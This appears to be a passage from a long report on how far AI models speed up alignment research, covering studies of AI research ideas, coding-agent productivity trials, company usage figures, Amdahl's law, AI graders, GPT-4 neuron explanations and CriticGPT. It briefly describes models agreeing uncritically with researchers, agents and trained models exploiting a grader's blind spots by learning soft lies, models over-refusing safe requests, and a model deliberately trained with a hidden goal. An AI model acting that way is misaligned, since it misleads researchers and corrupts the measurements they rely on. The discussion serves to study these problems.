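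The agent also used retrieval, gathering up to 120 papers on a topic, ranking them, and drawing on ten of the best each time it generated ideas. It produced 4,000 short ideas per topic, discarded near-duplicates and ranked the rest by having Claude compare them in pairs. For a separate group of 49 ideas, one of the researchers chose the agent's best by hand. Another model rewrote every proposal in the same style so that reviewers could not recognise the source from the writing. A group of 79 experts, 24 of whom had also written ideas, scored the proposals blind.

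Reviewers rated the agent's ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty on average and the human ideas 4.84, a difference that was statistically significant in three different tests. The agent's ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, 6.34 against 6.61, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The difference in overall score was significant only when a person had picked the agent's ideas, and then only in some of the tests.

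The experts did not submit their best ideas. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of theirs after joining the study, and on average they ranked them around the top 43% of their own past ideas. The agent often repeated itself. Of the 4,000 ideas it generated on a topic, only about 200 were distinct, counting an idea as a duplicate if its cosine similarity to an earlier one exceeded 0.8. A researcher who keeps asking it for more ideas will therefore get mostly duplicates.

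### What happened when researchers carried the ideas out

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether the higher novelty scores predicted better research. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea on a topic the researcher had chosen, without revealing whether a person or the agent had written it. People had written 19 of the ideas, two of them on safety, and the agent had written 24, four of them on safety. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. A panel of 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing the source of the ideas.

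| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The scores of the model's ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures. They also ended up lower than the human scores, but that difference was not statistically significant when each idea was given a single average score. The study is therefore good evidence that the first ratings of the model's ideas were too high, but much weaker evidence that the human ideas were better.

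The main reason for the drop is that reviewers had judged the proposals on the assumption that they would work. One had written that a proposal would make a solid paper if its experiments succeeded, while admitting that the method might not work. Once the proposals had been carried out, reviewers could look at the results. They also noticed missing comparisons with existing methods, heavy computing requirements and poorly chosen measures, which they had almost entirely overlooked in the proposals.

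Feasibility explains a little more. The agent tended to propose large studies with human raters, such as native speakers judging whether a model's answers suited their culture. Reviewers found these proposals exciting, but the people who carried out the projects replaced the raters with a language model. They did this for six of the agent's ideas and none of the human ones. Removing those six did not change the conclusions, so feasibility cannot be the main cause.

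Selection may also have contributed, though Si and colleagues did not isolate its effect. The agent's proposals were the ones that read best out of a large pool, and choosing this way favours ideas that sound better than they turn out to be. A human writer who submits the one idea she has just thought of does much less of this filtering.

The results are weak evidence about alignment. Six safety projects are too few to compare, and the examples Si and colleagues published were about making models forget information or resist attacks. Many alignment proposals, unlike prompting methods, also can't be tried in a few weeks. The model is from 2024, and newer ones may have better ideas, but those ideas still need testing before their ratings mean much. Where a benchmark exists, agents can now do that testing themselves, as Chen and colleagues' agents did for ten alignment failures in 2026.

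### Criticism and drafting

The survey respondents most wanted feedback, where the researcher supplies a draft or an argument and the model returns objections. The most awkward failure is uncritical agreement, because it looks like success. Demski complained about this in 2024. A researcher can test for it by presenting her argument in one conversation and the opposite argument in another. If the model praises both, its praise is not evidence that her argument is good.

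Si and colleagues also tested whether models could judge ideas. They asked several systems to tell the proposals that experts had rated highest from those rated lowest, a task where guessing would be right half the time. The best system, built on Claude 3.5, was right 53.3% of the time, and two versions using GPT-4o managed 50% and 45%. The human experts were not much better. When Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers in half, the two halves' ratings matched 56.1% of the time.

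The same Claude ranker had done much better when shown pairs of conference submissions rewritten as proposals, picking the accepted paper 71.4% of the time. Those submissions described finished projects, so the proposals may have contained hints about what had worked. Either way, scores from a model that can sort finished papers may be nearly useless for sorting plans.

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier research that found a different bias in models' written reviews, which focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty compared with experts' reviews. A researcher who uses such a review may still find a missing control, but she is less likely to learn that the question isn't worth asking.

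For drafting, a researcher supplies notes and claims, and the model returns readable prose. The model may change a claim while improving the sentence, for example by turning "one copy lied more often in this run" into "rewarding sales causes lying". In a small test of the style rewriting in the 2024 study, experts did no better than chance at telling the rewritten human proposals from the agent's. One of the study's researchers still checked every human proposal by hand to make sure the rewriting had not changed its content.

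If anyone can produce polished prose, readers lose one way to judge which drafts deserve their time. The flood of papers that the survey respondents feared may be starting in mathematics. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) counted 377 new combinatorics papers on the main preprint server in January 2026 and 743 in July. METR takes this as a sign that AI is contributing to more work, but cautions that the number of papers does not measure discoveries.

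### Evidence on conceptual alignment work

None of this settles whether a model can help decide what alignment requires, such as what should count as a lie. Most of the argument has been about whether language models can have new ideas at all. In *Have LLMs Generated Novel Insights?* (2025), Demski discussed Cole Wyeth's claim that language models had made no novel connections in any area of science, and asked readers for counterexamples. He thought it plausible that some existed, and offered a rumour about a chemist whose synthesis had failed until a model suggested a fix that the chemist could not find anywhere online.

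The replies show how hard such cases are to judge. One reader proposed FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model wrote millions of programs, a few of which solved a known type of problem in combinatorics better than before. Another objected that the model was only one part of a larger search system. Google's "co-scientist" had given a team of biologists five hypotheses, one of which matched their unpublished result, but a commenter reported that the team had apparently given the system a related paper of their own. In a third case, mathematicians credited models with an interesting conjecture and an elegant proof, but they had picked these out from many wrong ones and had already proved the result themselves.

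One commenter concluded from the mathematicians' paper that, since much original thinking consists of producing half-formed ideas and rejecting most of them, a model could produce more of the ideas while a person spent more time rejecting them. The commenter thought the two would share credit for any insight. A sceptic replied that, in their experience, models always felt "almost useful" for mathematical research but never became useful, though they did help with prototyping and debugging code.

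Developers were more optimistic. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, its president, Greg Brockman, said top scientists had told the company that these were the first models to produce good and useful new ideas. His account is second-hand, and OpenAI sells the models. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) doubted that experts would easily agree on what counts as a discovery by AI.

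Wyeth's claim is now out of date for mathematics. METR's August 2026 review lists a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, that a mathematician found with Anthropic's Claude Fable. It also credits GPT-5.4 Pro and a human collaborator with solving one of Ben Green's 100 open problems, and OpenAI's Astra with solving half of another. METR concludes that discovery has sped up sharply for software vulnerabilities and somewhat for mathematics, but finds no clear change in algorithm optimisation.

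These successes make models more promising for the mathematical side of alignment theory. One respondent to the 2022 survey wished for a "math specialist" that would turn intuitions into formal statements and try to prove them. A model that proves theorems can do the second part. The formal statements are harder to check, because a proof can be valid even if its definitions miss what the researcher meant. For example, if she defines a lie as any false statement, a model may prove many theorems about "lying" that have nothing to do with deception.

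METR notes that problems where people can measure progress with a single number are usually easy to check. It also warns that a discovery made with a simple prompt can depend on less visible human expertise in choosing the problem and verifying the answer. Conceptual alignment research relies on both kinds of expertise.

Neither METR's data nor the studies by Si and colleagues cover this kind of work. The evidence here is testimony, such as Demski's disappointment in 2024 and Africa's expectation in 2026 that AI will help with brainstorming without replacing human judgement. These accounts involve different models used in different ways, and the people giving them were not blinded. Benchmarks would help, and Cotton-Barratt has called for some. According to METR, tests of discovery are hard to interpret in any field, partly because it can be unclear whether the problems are significant, whether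 the answers were in the training data, and how much of the work the human experts did. In conceptual alignment research, the experts marking the test might also disagree about which answers are right.

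## Writing code and running experiments

Help with code is easier to measure than help with ideas because programming tasks have a clear start and end, so researchers can time them with and without a model. Researchers have run such trials, and AI companies have tracked how their own staff use coding agents. Very little of this evidence comes from people who work on alignment.

### From specification to results

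Suppose the researcher with the simulated shop hands her experiment to a coding agent. She first writes a specification that states which small model to train, the reward for each copy, what counts as a lie, and how much computing time the agent may use. She should also write down, before the experiment runs, which result would count against her hypothesis, because otherwise she or the agent can probably find a reading of the data that supports it.

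The agent then reads her existing code and writes the training script. It also writes a grader, the program or prompted model that decides whether each reply contains a lie. It tests everything on a few conversations, reads any error messages and fixes the code.

Agents do this work best when someone else has set the goal. At every release, Anthropic asks its new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model, while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the gain depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so the result does not imply a 52-fold gain in real training.

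Anthropic supplied the correctness checks for that test, but in the shop experiment the researcher has to supply her own. Before the full run, she might label 100 replies by hand, without seeing the grader's verdicts, and then compare her labels with them. She should also check how the agent split the conversations between training and testing.

Next the agent starts the training runs and watches them. If one crashes overnight, the agent can look for the cause and restart it. The researcher needs a record of everything the agent changes. For example, if training becomes unstable for one of the two model copies, the agent might reduce the size of that copy's training steps. This is often sensible engineering, but if the agent leaves the other copy alone, the two copies no longer differ only in their reward.

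At the end, the agent counts the lies, draws the graphs and drafts a summary. Leike reports in *Alignment is not solved* that Claude now does most of the transcript reading at Anthropic. A researcher can't read thousands of conversations closely, but she can read a random sample and ask how many conversations the analysis left out, and why.

Researchers can also adapt a general agent to this work. *Automating AI safety* lists projects, each meant to take a week to three months, that would make coding agents better at running technical safety experiments.

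### Errors that leave the program running

In an alignment experiment, errors that produce believable numbers do more damage than errors that are easy to notice, such as a wrong index that makes a sales assistant ask for refunds.

A faulty grader, for example, can make the difference between two copies look smaller than it is. Suppose one copy lies in 30% of its replies and the other in 10%, and the grader catches 60% of lies but wrongly flags 10% of honest replies. The measured lying rate will be 25% for the first copy (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) and 15% for the second, a difference of 10 percentage points instead of the real 20.

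The grader's errors do more harm when they differ between the two copies. Suppose both copies lie in 20% of their replies, but one tells blunt lies and the one rewarded for politeness tells soft ones. If the grader catches 80% of blunt lies and 40% of soft ones, with no false alarms, it will report lying rates of 16% and 8%. The researcher would conclude that rewarding politeness halves lying, when it only makes the lies softer. An agent told to find a training method that reduces lying can add to the problem, because it will keep whatever lowers the grader's count, including training that teaches a copy to lie softly.

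Test data can leak into training. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether training a copy of a model on honest conversations makes it honest about products it has never discussed. She has 2,000 conversations about 100 products, and her coding agent sets aside a random fifth of the conversations for testing. Each product comes up in about 20 conversations, so practically every product in the test also appears in training. The copy can do well by remembering details from training, such as how much a particular kettle holds. To test honesty about unfamiliar products, the agent has to set aside all the conversations about some of the products. Both versions of the code run without errors, and the leaky one will probably give the better score.

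### Trials with software developers

The best-known test of whether AI speeds up programming found that it slowed developers down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

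The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The study randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI, so developers choosing to use AI on easier work can't explain the result. The result applies to experts working on code they knew well, with tools that are now long out of date.

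METR began a larger trial in August 2025. METR (2026) reported the results the following February but warned that they were an unreliable guide to AI's current effect on developers' speed. The data came from 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more). The new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more), so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

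The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them declined to take part, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

For example, suppose AI halves the time a developer needs for five tasks and makes no difference to five others. If the developer submits only the second five, even a perfectly run trial will find no effect. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speed-up.

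METR also describes smaller problems. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Some wrote different amounts of documentation, or different tests, depending on whether they had AI. Developers using agents found it hard to record how long a task took, because they worked on something else while they waited.

### A company that set a target

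A study of everyone at one company doesn't depend on volunteers, but it isn't randomised. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a customer-support software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a twelve-month goal of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) that each engineer merged. By April 2026, active developers were writing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

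He and colleagues attributed only part of this to AI. They compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. About 12% came when a developer first used AI, and the rest built up with use.

Even this estimate is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. A heavy workload may lead someone to use more AI. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, but neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

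Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, against a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. This fits the slowdown that Becker and colleagues found in mature projects, although the tools had also improved between the two studies. Alignment experiments often need new code, so alignment researchers might see gains closer to the larger figure, but that is a guess based on results from a company that makes a different product.

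Much of the burden fell on reviewers. The company's pull requests increased 3.1-fold while its reviewers increased by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review expanded to cover 84% of pull requests.

Developers undid merged changes no more often than before, so He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. This is somewhat reassuring for a software company, but developers undo a change when they notice that something is broken, so this measure can miss errors that cause no visible failure, such as a grader overlooking soft lies.

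### Evidence from closer to alignment

Neither METR's trials nor the study by He and colleagues sampled alignment researchers. METR (2026) surveyed a slightly more relevant group of 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers, between February and April 2026. METR asked, in three different wordings, how much AI had increased the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The median answer for speed was 3 times. METR had expected the speed figure to be higher, because AI makes some less important tasks quick enough to be worth doing, such as building an interactive display for data that a researcher could have read in a table.

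METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and METR did not report results for alignment researchers separately.

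METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) comes closest to measuring how much time coding agents save safety researchers. It covers 5,305 Claude Code sessions from January 2026 by seven of METR's technical staff. A language model read a condensed version of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts. Dividing these estimates by the time each person spent gave time savings factors of between 1.5 and 13.

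METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound. In a check against 34 human estimates, the language model's time estimates were usually longer. The sessions also exclude work the staff did without Claude Code. Some of the work would never have been done without Claude Code, including three and a half of the eight pull requests in one set. The person with the largest time saving ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one.

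In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, a safety researcher guessed that 6 to 12 months of progress in tools might make research 1.5 to 2 times faster than the year before. The researcher's own experiments had become slower to repeat after they moved from toy models to real ones, because training took longer and the results were less clear. A coding agent does little to shorten training and may not help much with unclear results.

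### What OpenAI and Anthropic have counted

Both companies have measured their own staff's use of agents they also sell. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a workday. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked.

The Fortune article *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described OpenAI's claim as more than three days of research output for each day that people work. OpenAI's actual claim is weaker because it counts the time agents run rather than what they produce, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still adds an agent-workday.

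OpenAI also sorted the text its agents produced, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI. The scheme divides AI research into six phases:

- deciding what to work on
- designing ideas and specifications
- building code and datasets
- running training and tests
- analysing results
- communicating them

In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category by token count. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. Token counts may understate planning, since a decision to drop a project fits into one sentence while the project's code may take thousands of lines. Still, OpenAI reports that people continue to set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

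Agents also needed a good deal of steering. Someone intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that OpenAI estimated would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the uncertain cases. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company also had much more computing power than in 2025.

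OpenAI counts people who build infrastructure and manage projects as "researchers." Its text doesn't give separate figures for alignment work, even though building an automated alignment researcher is one of the company's reasons for automating research.

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

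In March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 people across its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Companies cite polls like this when they judge whether a model has reached their thresholds for AI research. METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) and pointed out that calibrated answers are hard to get. None of the June figures separates alignment research from other work.

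In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The 26% measures something different from the 80%, because Claude could write nearly all the code for a project that a person leads.

### Why faster coding speeds up research by less

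Suppose a researcher spends a share *p* of her time on work that an agent makes *s* times faster. If a project used to take one unit of time, the part without help still takes 1 − *p*, and the rest now takes *p*/*s*. The whole project is therefore faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Under Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, the time a researcher spends on other work limits her overall gain from faster coding. If coding takes 40% of her time and becomes five times faster, her overall speedup is 1 / (0.6 + 0.08), or about 1.47. Even an agent that coded instantly would only raise it to 1.67.

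| Share of work accelerated | 5 times faster | 100 times faster | Takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.47 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 4.8 | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 5.0 | 91 | 1,000 |

The last column shows the maximum speedup, which is the limit behind Leike's remark to AXRP about automating at least 99% of tasks. Research reaches that maximum only if the agents' share of the work takes no time. If the agents are 100 times faster than people, automating 99% of the work makes research about 50 times faster instead of 100.

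The table shows shares of hours, not of tasks. The two are equal in *Could we automate AI alignment research?*, which illustrates the law with 100 one-hour tasks. But if the tasks varied in length and an agent instantly did 90 short ones that took up half of the researcher's hours, it would only double her speed.

The gain therefore varies between kinds of alignment research. If coding and debugging became five times faster, the respondent to the 2022 survey who spent at least 70% of their interpretability study time on them would finish a study about 2.3 times as fast. With the same improvement, a theorist who codes for a tenth of the week would work about 9% faster.

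In the formula, *p* is the share of work time that coding would take without AI, which is easy to confuse with its share of the current day. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours a day coding with Claude Code, at four times the old speed, and four hours in meetings. Without AI, the same work would take 20 hours, 16 of them coding, so *p* is 0.8 and the researcher is 2.5 times as productive. Using coding's current share, 0.5, would give only 1.6.

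Amdahl's law also assumes that people do the same mix of work as before. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, used a more flexible model to interpret Anthropic's eightfold increase in code. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and every project still needed code and other work in the old proportions, instant coding could at most double the number of projects and the amount of code. Because code grew eightfold, Anthropic's researchers must be using more of it for each unit of other work. They might be running extra experiments where they once had to think harder, or they might be producing longer programs and tools that hardly matter.

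Kwa's simplest model is *Y* = *c*^β × *r*^(1−β), where *Y* is research output, *c* is code, *r* is everything else, and β is the share of time that coding took before AI. He set β at one half, partly because people he asked found it reasonable. If AI doesn't help with other tasks, eight times the code gives √8, or 2.83, times the output. The estimate falls to between 1.84 and 2.08 if AI helps less with important code and also writes code 1.83 times as long as human code for the same purpose. Kwa settled on about 2.5, but others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

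Research at a whole company would speed up by less, because it also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that, if computing power stays the same, the overall speed-up is the researchers' speed-up raised to the power 0.55. A 2.83-fold speed-up for researchers would then become a 1.77-fold speed-up for research and development overall.

Agents could raise these limits by taking over some of the decisions. Anthropic selected 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models for a better next step. A Claude judge that could see how the session ended preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.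 Researchers don't know in advance which kind of moment they are in, so they can't use these results to decide when to hand a decision to a model.

The formula must also include time spent checking. Suppose coding used to take the shop researcher 20 of the 50 hours in an experiment. An agent cuts this to four hours, but she spends another four labelling replies and inspecting the test data. Coding is then 2.5 times faster instead of five, and the whole experiment is 1.32 times faster instead of 1.47.

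Human code review also became a bottleneck at Anthropic as its staff merged more code. The company now has Claude review every proposed change as well. When it tested this reviewer on old code, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat website. Anthropic gives no comparable figure for faulty graders or leaked test data, which may never cause an incident that anyone notices.

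## Evaluating model outputs and examining models

In the shop experiment, the researcher can rewrite a bad script from the coding agent, but the grader is part of the measurement, so its mistakes directly affect her results. Since 2023, researchers have used general models as instruments to grade answers, explain parts of other networks, find bugs and question other models. The evidence is better for these uses than for reading or planning, because people can often test an instrument on cases where they already know the answer.

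### GPT-4 as a grader

OpenAI used GPT-4 as a grader during GPT-4's own training. An early version of the model gave an outline of how to build a bomb but refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), both kinds of fault can arise when the people who rate answers get vague instructions.

OpenAI's remedy was a set of *rule-based reward models*. Each was GPT-4 itself, with a prompt containing the answer to be graded, a rubric written by people and, optionally, the user's request. The rubric could work like a multiple-choice question. In one example, GPT-4 had to put the answer into one of four classes:

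- a refusal in the desired style
- a refusal in an undesired style, such as an evasive or rambling one
- an answer with disallowed content
- a safe answer that does not refuse

The class then determined part of the reward in RLHF. The model being trained earned a reward for refusing harmful requests and for answering requests that OpenAI knew were safe.

GPT-4 needed no extra training to work as a grader, only a rubric and a suitable set of requests. The finished model responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. That figure doesn't show how much the graders contributed, because it compares two whole models, and OpenAI had also added training data and had experts attack the model.

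Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, tested a more elaborate version at OpenAI. They had noticed that language models judge a single specific statement more accurately than a whole policy. So they split the rubric into statements such as "contains a short apology" or "criticizes the user's request", and had the grader estimate the probability that each was true. The reward for an answer was then

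total reward = usual reward + *w*₁φ₁ + *w*₂φ₂ + …

where each φ is mostly one of those probabilities and each *w* is a weight. They fitted the weights on synthetic answers whose correct ranking they knew.

In a made-up example from the shop, the usual reward favours persuasive replies, giving 2 to a lie and 1.5 to an honest reply. The researcher adds one statement, "contains a false claim", with a weight of −3. The grader gives this statement a probability of 0.9 for a blunt lie, so the lie's total reward is 2 − 2.7 = −0.7. The honest reply gets 0.1, for a total of 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2. But if the grader gives a soft lie only 0.2, its total is 2 − 0.6 = 1.4, and training will favour soft lies over honesty. Rubric-based graders have become a trend, and the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns that models in training may exploit incomplete rubrics or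 a grader's mistakes.

Mu and colleagues checked their graders against 518 hand-labelled answers. The smallest of four models judged 44% of the statements about these answers correctly, which is worse than chance. The next two scored 68% and 75%, and the largest scored 94%. A prompt and a rubric are therefore enough only if the model is already capable. The 94% is probably slightly too high, because the researchers had adjusted the prompts by hand using the same 518 answers.

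"Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety" compares trained models using a score out of 100 that combines safety with usefulness. The model trained with rule-based rewards scored 97.1, and the one trained with human safety ratings scored 91.7. A model trained only to be helpful scored 95.8, so the human ratings had lowered the combined score, mainly by making the model refuse too many safe requests. In one experiment, some human raters also preferred answers about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which would not help someone in another country.

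Mu and colleagues used a model trained only to be helpful as the grader, because it labelled disallowed content more precisely than the finished assistant did. They assumed that people had already agreed on what the assistant should and shouldn't do. The grader applied that decision to thousands of answers but did not help make it. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* states that the company has used rule-based rewards since GPT-4's launch.

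### Explaining the neurons of GPT-2 XL

Rubrics apply only to what a model writes, and a model might write honest answers for the wrong reasons. Interpretability researchers therefore study the network's internals. A neuron in a language model produces a number, its *activation*, for each token it processes. Researchers used to read the passages that activated a neuron most strongly and guess what those passages had in common, which is too slow for a network with hundreds of thousands of neurons.

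In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, handed this job to GPT-4. The neurons belonged to GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. The technology news site The Decoder described three steps, which work as follows:

1. GPT-4 sees passages of text along with the neuron's activations, and writes a short explanation, such as "days of the week".
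2. GPT-4 then uses the explanation to simulate the neuron, predicting how strongly it will activate on each token.
3. A program compares the predictions with the real activations and gives the explanation a score.

The score is the Pearson correlation coefficient between the neuron's real and predicted activations across all the tokens. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, and 0 means that the two have no linear relation.

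The study covered all 307,200 neurons, and OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. By OpenAI's count, just over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, or about a third of 1%. Critics of the study later counted about 1,700. Most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and GPT-4 explained many interesting neurons poorly. People wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did. Scores improved when OpenAI used a more capable explainer, or asked GPT-4 to come up with counterexamples and revise its explanation.

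Even the few explanations with high scores were often inaccurate. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the explanations of 300 neurons with scores of at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fitted each explanation, and the neuron activated on 64% of them. The "days of the week" neuron, for example, activated on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. They also collected text that activated each neuron, and the explanation covered only half of it. Among these 300 neurons, explanations with higher scores were not more accurate.

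The score misses such errors because it uses only ten passages, five that activate the neuron most strongly and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates on "2000" but never on "2001", with the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is wrong, but only a passage containing "2001" would reveal this. If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the explanation will almost always get a perfect score.

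Huang and colleagues used a stricter standard than OpenAI in one respect. They counted any activation above zero, while OpenAI claimed that a score of 0.8 meant the explanation accounted for most of what activated the neuron strongly. Some of the text that the explanations failed to cover may have activated the neurons only faintly, but this doesn't explain the missing Thursdays.

In their second test, Huang and colleagues checked whether the neurons affect the model's output. They gave GPT-2 XL a sentence such as "The year after 2023 is", but replaced a neuron's activation with the one it has for "The year after 2000 is". If that neuron represents the year, the model should now answer 2001. They ran tests like this on groups of neurons whose explanations mentioned numbers, verbs, times or places. On most tasks, choosing neurons by GPT-4's explanations changed the output about as much as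 choosing them at random, though the explanations did somewhat better for numbers. A simple method that chose neurons by their activation on the relevant words did far better than either.

OpenAI had not claimed to pass this test, and had warned that its explanations described only what a neuron responds to, not how it affects the rest of the network. But safety researchers usually care about those effects. A researcher who tries to stop a model from lying by switching off its "deception" neurons could switch off the wrong ones if the explanations don't capture what the neurons do.

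GPT-4's performance is weak evidence of what a 2026 model could do, and better explainers did raise the average score. But a better explainer doesn't fix a weak scoring method. Huang and colleagues also doubted that single neurons were the right things to explain, since important structure is probably spread across many of them. By 2025 Anthropic had given an agent interpretability tools for investigating a model and judged the agent by whether it discovered the model's hidden goal. This tests usefulness more convincingly than a correlation does, but researchers had deliberately trained the model to have that goal.

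### CriticGPT and the general model it came from

OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, June 2024) compared CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model trained to find mistakes in code, with ChatGPT models that started from the same pretrained model. Neither the work on graders nor the neuron study had compared a general model with a version of it trained for the job. CriticGPT was part of what OpenAI had called the second phase of its alignment work, using AI to help people evaluate AI.

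To create training data for CriticGPT, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one as if they had caught it in a review. They were asked to check that an early critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find. The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Since they knew where the bug was, they could easily tell which critiques had found it. A reward model was trained on these rankings and then used to train CriticGPT.

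In one published example of a useful critique, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only inside a folder called "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that files in a similarly named folder, such as "/safedir2", would also pass the check.

The two most quoted results are percentages that measure different things, but both come from code with naturally occurring bugs that an earlier reviewer had caught.

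| Which critique did contractors prefer? | Share of comparisons | 69% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT's over ChatGPT's | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8 |
| One by a person with CriticGPT over one by a person alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8 |
| CriticGPT's over one by a person alone | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1 |

The first row shows the value of the special training and corresponds to the 63% in OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024). The second row shows the value of giving a reviewer the trained critic, and is the basis for OpenAI's claim that people with CriticGPT outperform people without it 60% of the time. The third row is easy to confuse with the first because the paper's abstract also gives a figure of 63%, but for CriticGPT against people. The intervals are narrower than the usual 95% intervals, but all three would stay above 50% if they were twice as wide.

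The 60% measures how often one critique was preferred to another, not the share of bugs that assisted reviewers caught or how many more they caught. The table also shows no evidence that adding a person made CriticGPT's critiques more popular. CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. People working with CriticGPT did so less often than CriticGPT alone but more often than people alone, mostly because they deleted some of its comments. They rarely added their own.

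False alarms are hard to eliminate because a critic that makes more claims also finds more real bugs. McAleese and colleagues added a search procedure that generates 28 partial or complete critiques and picks one by its quality score plus a bonus for length. With a larger bonus, the selected critiques find more problems but also contain more false alarms. They did not know which balance would be best for training a model, and they described the remaining false alarm rate as quite high.

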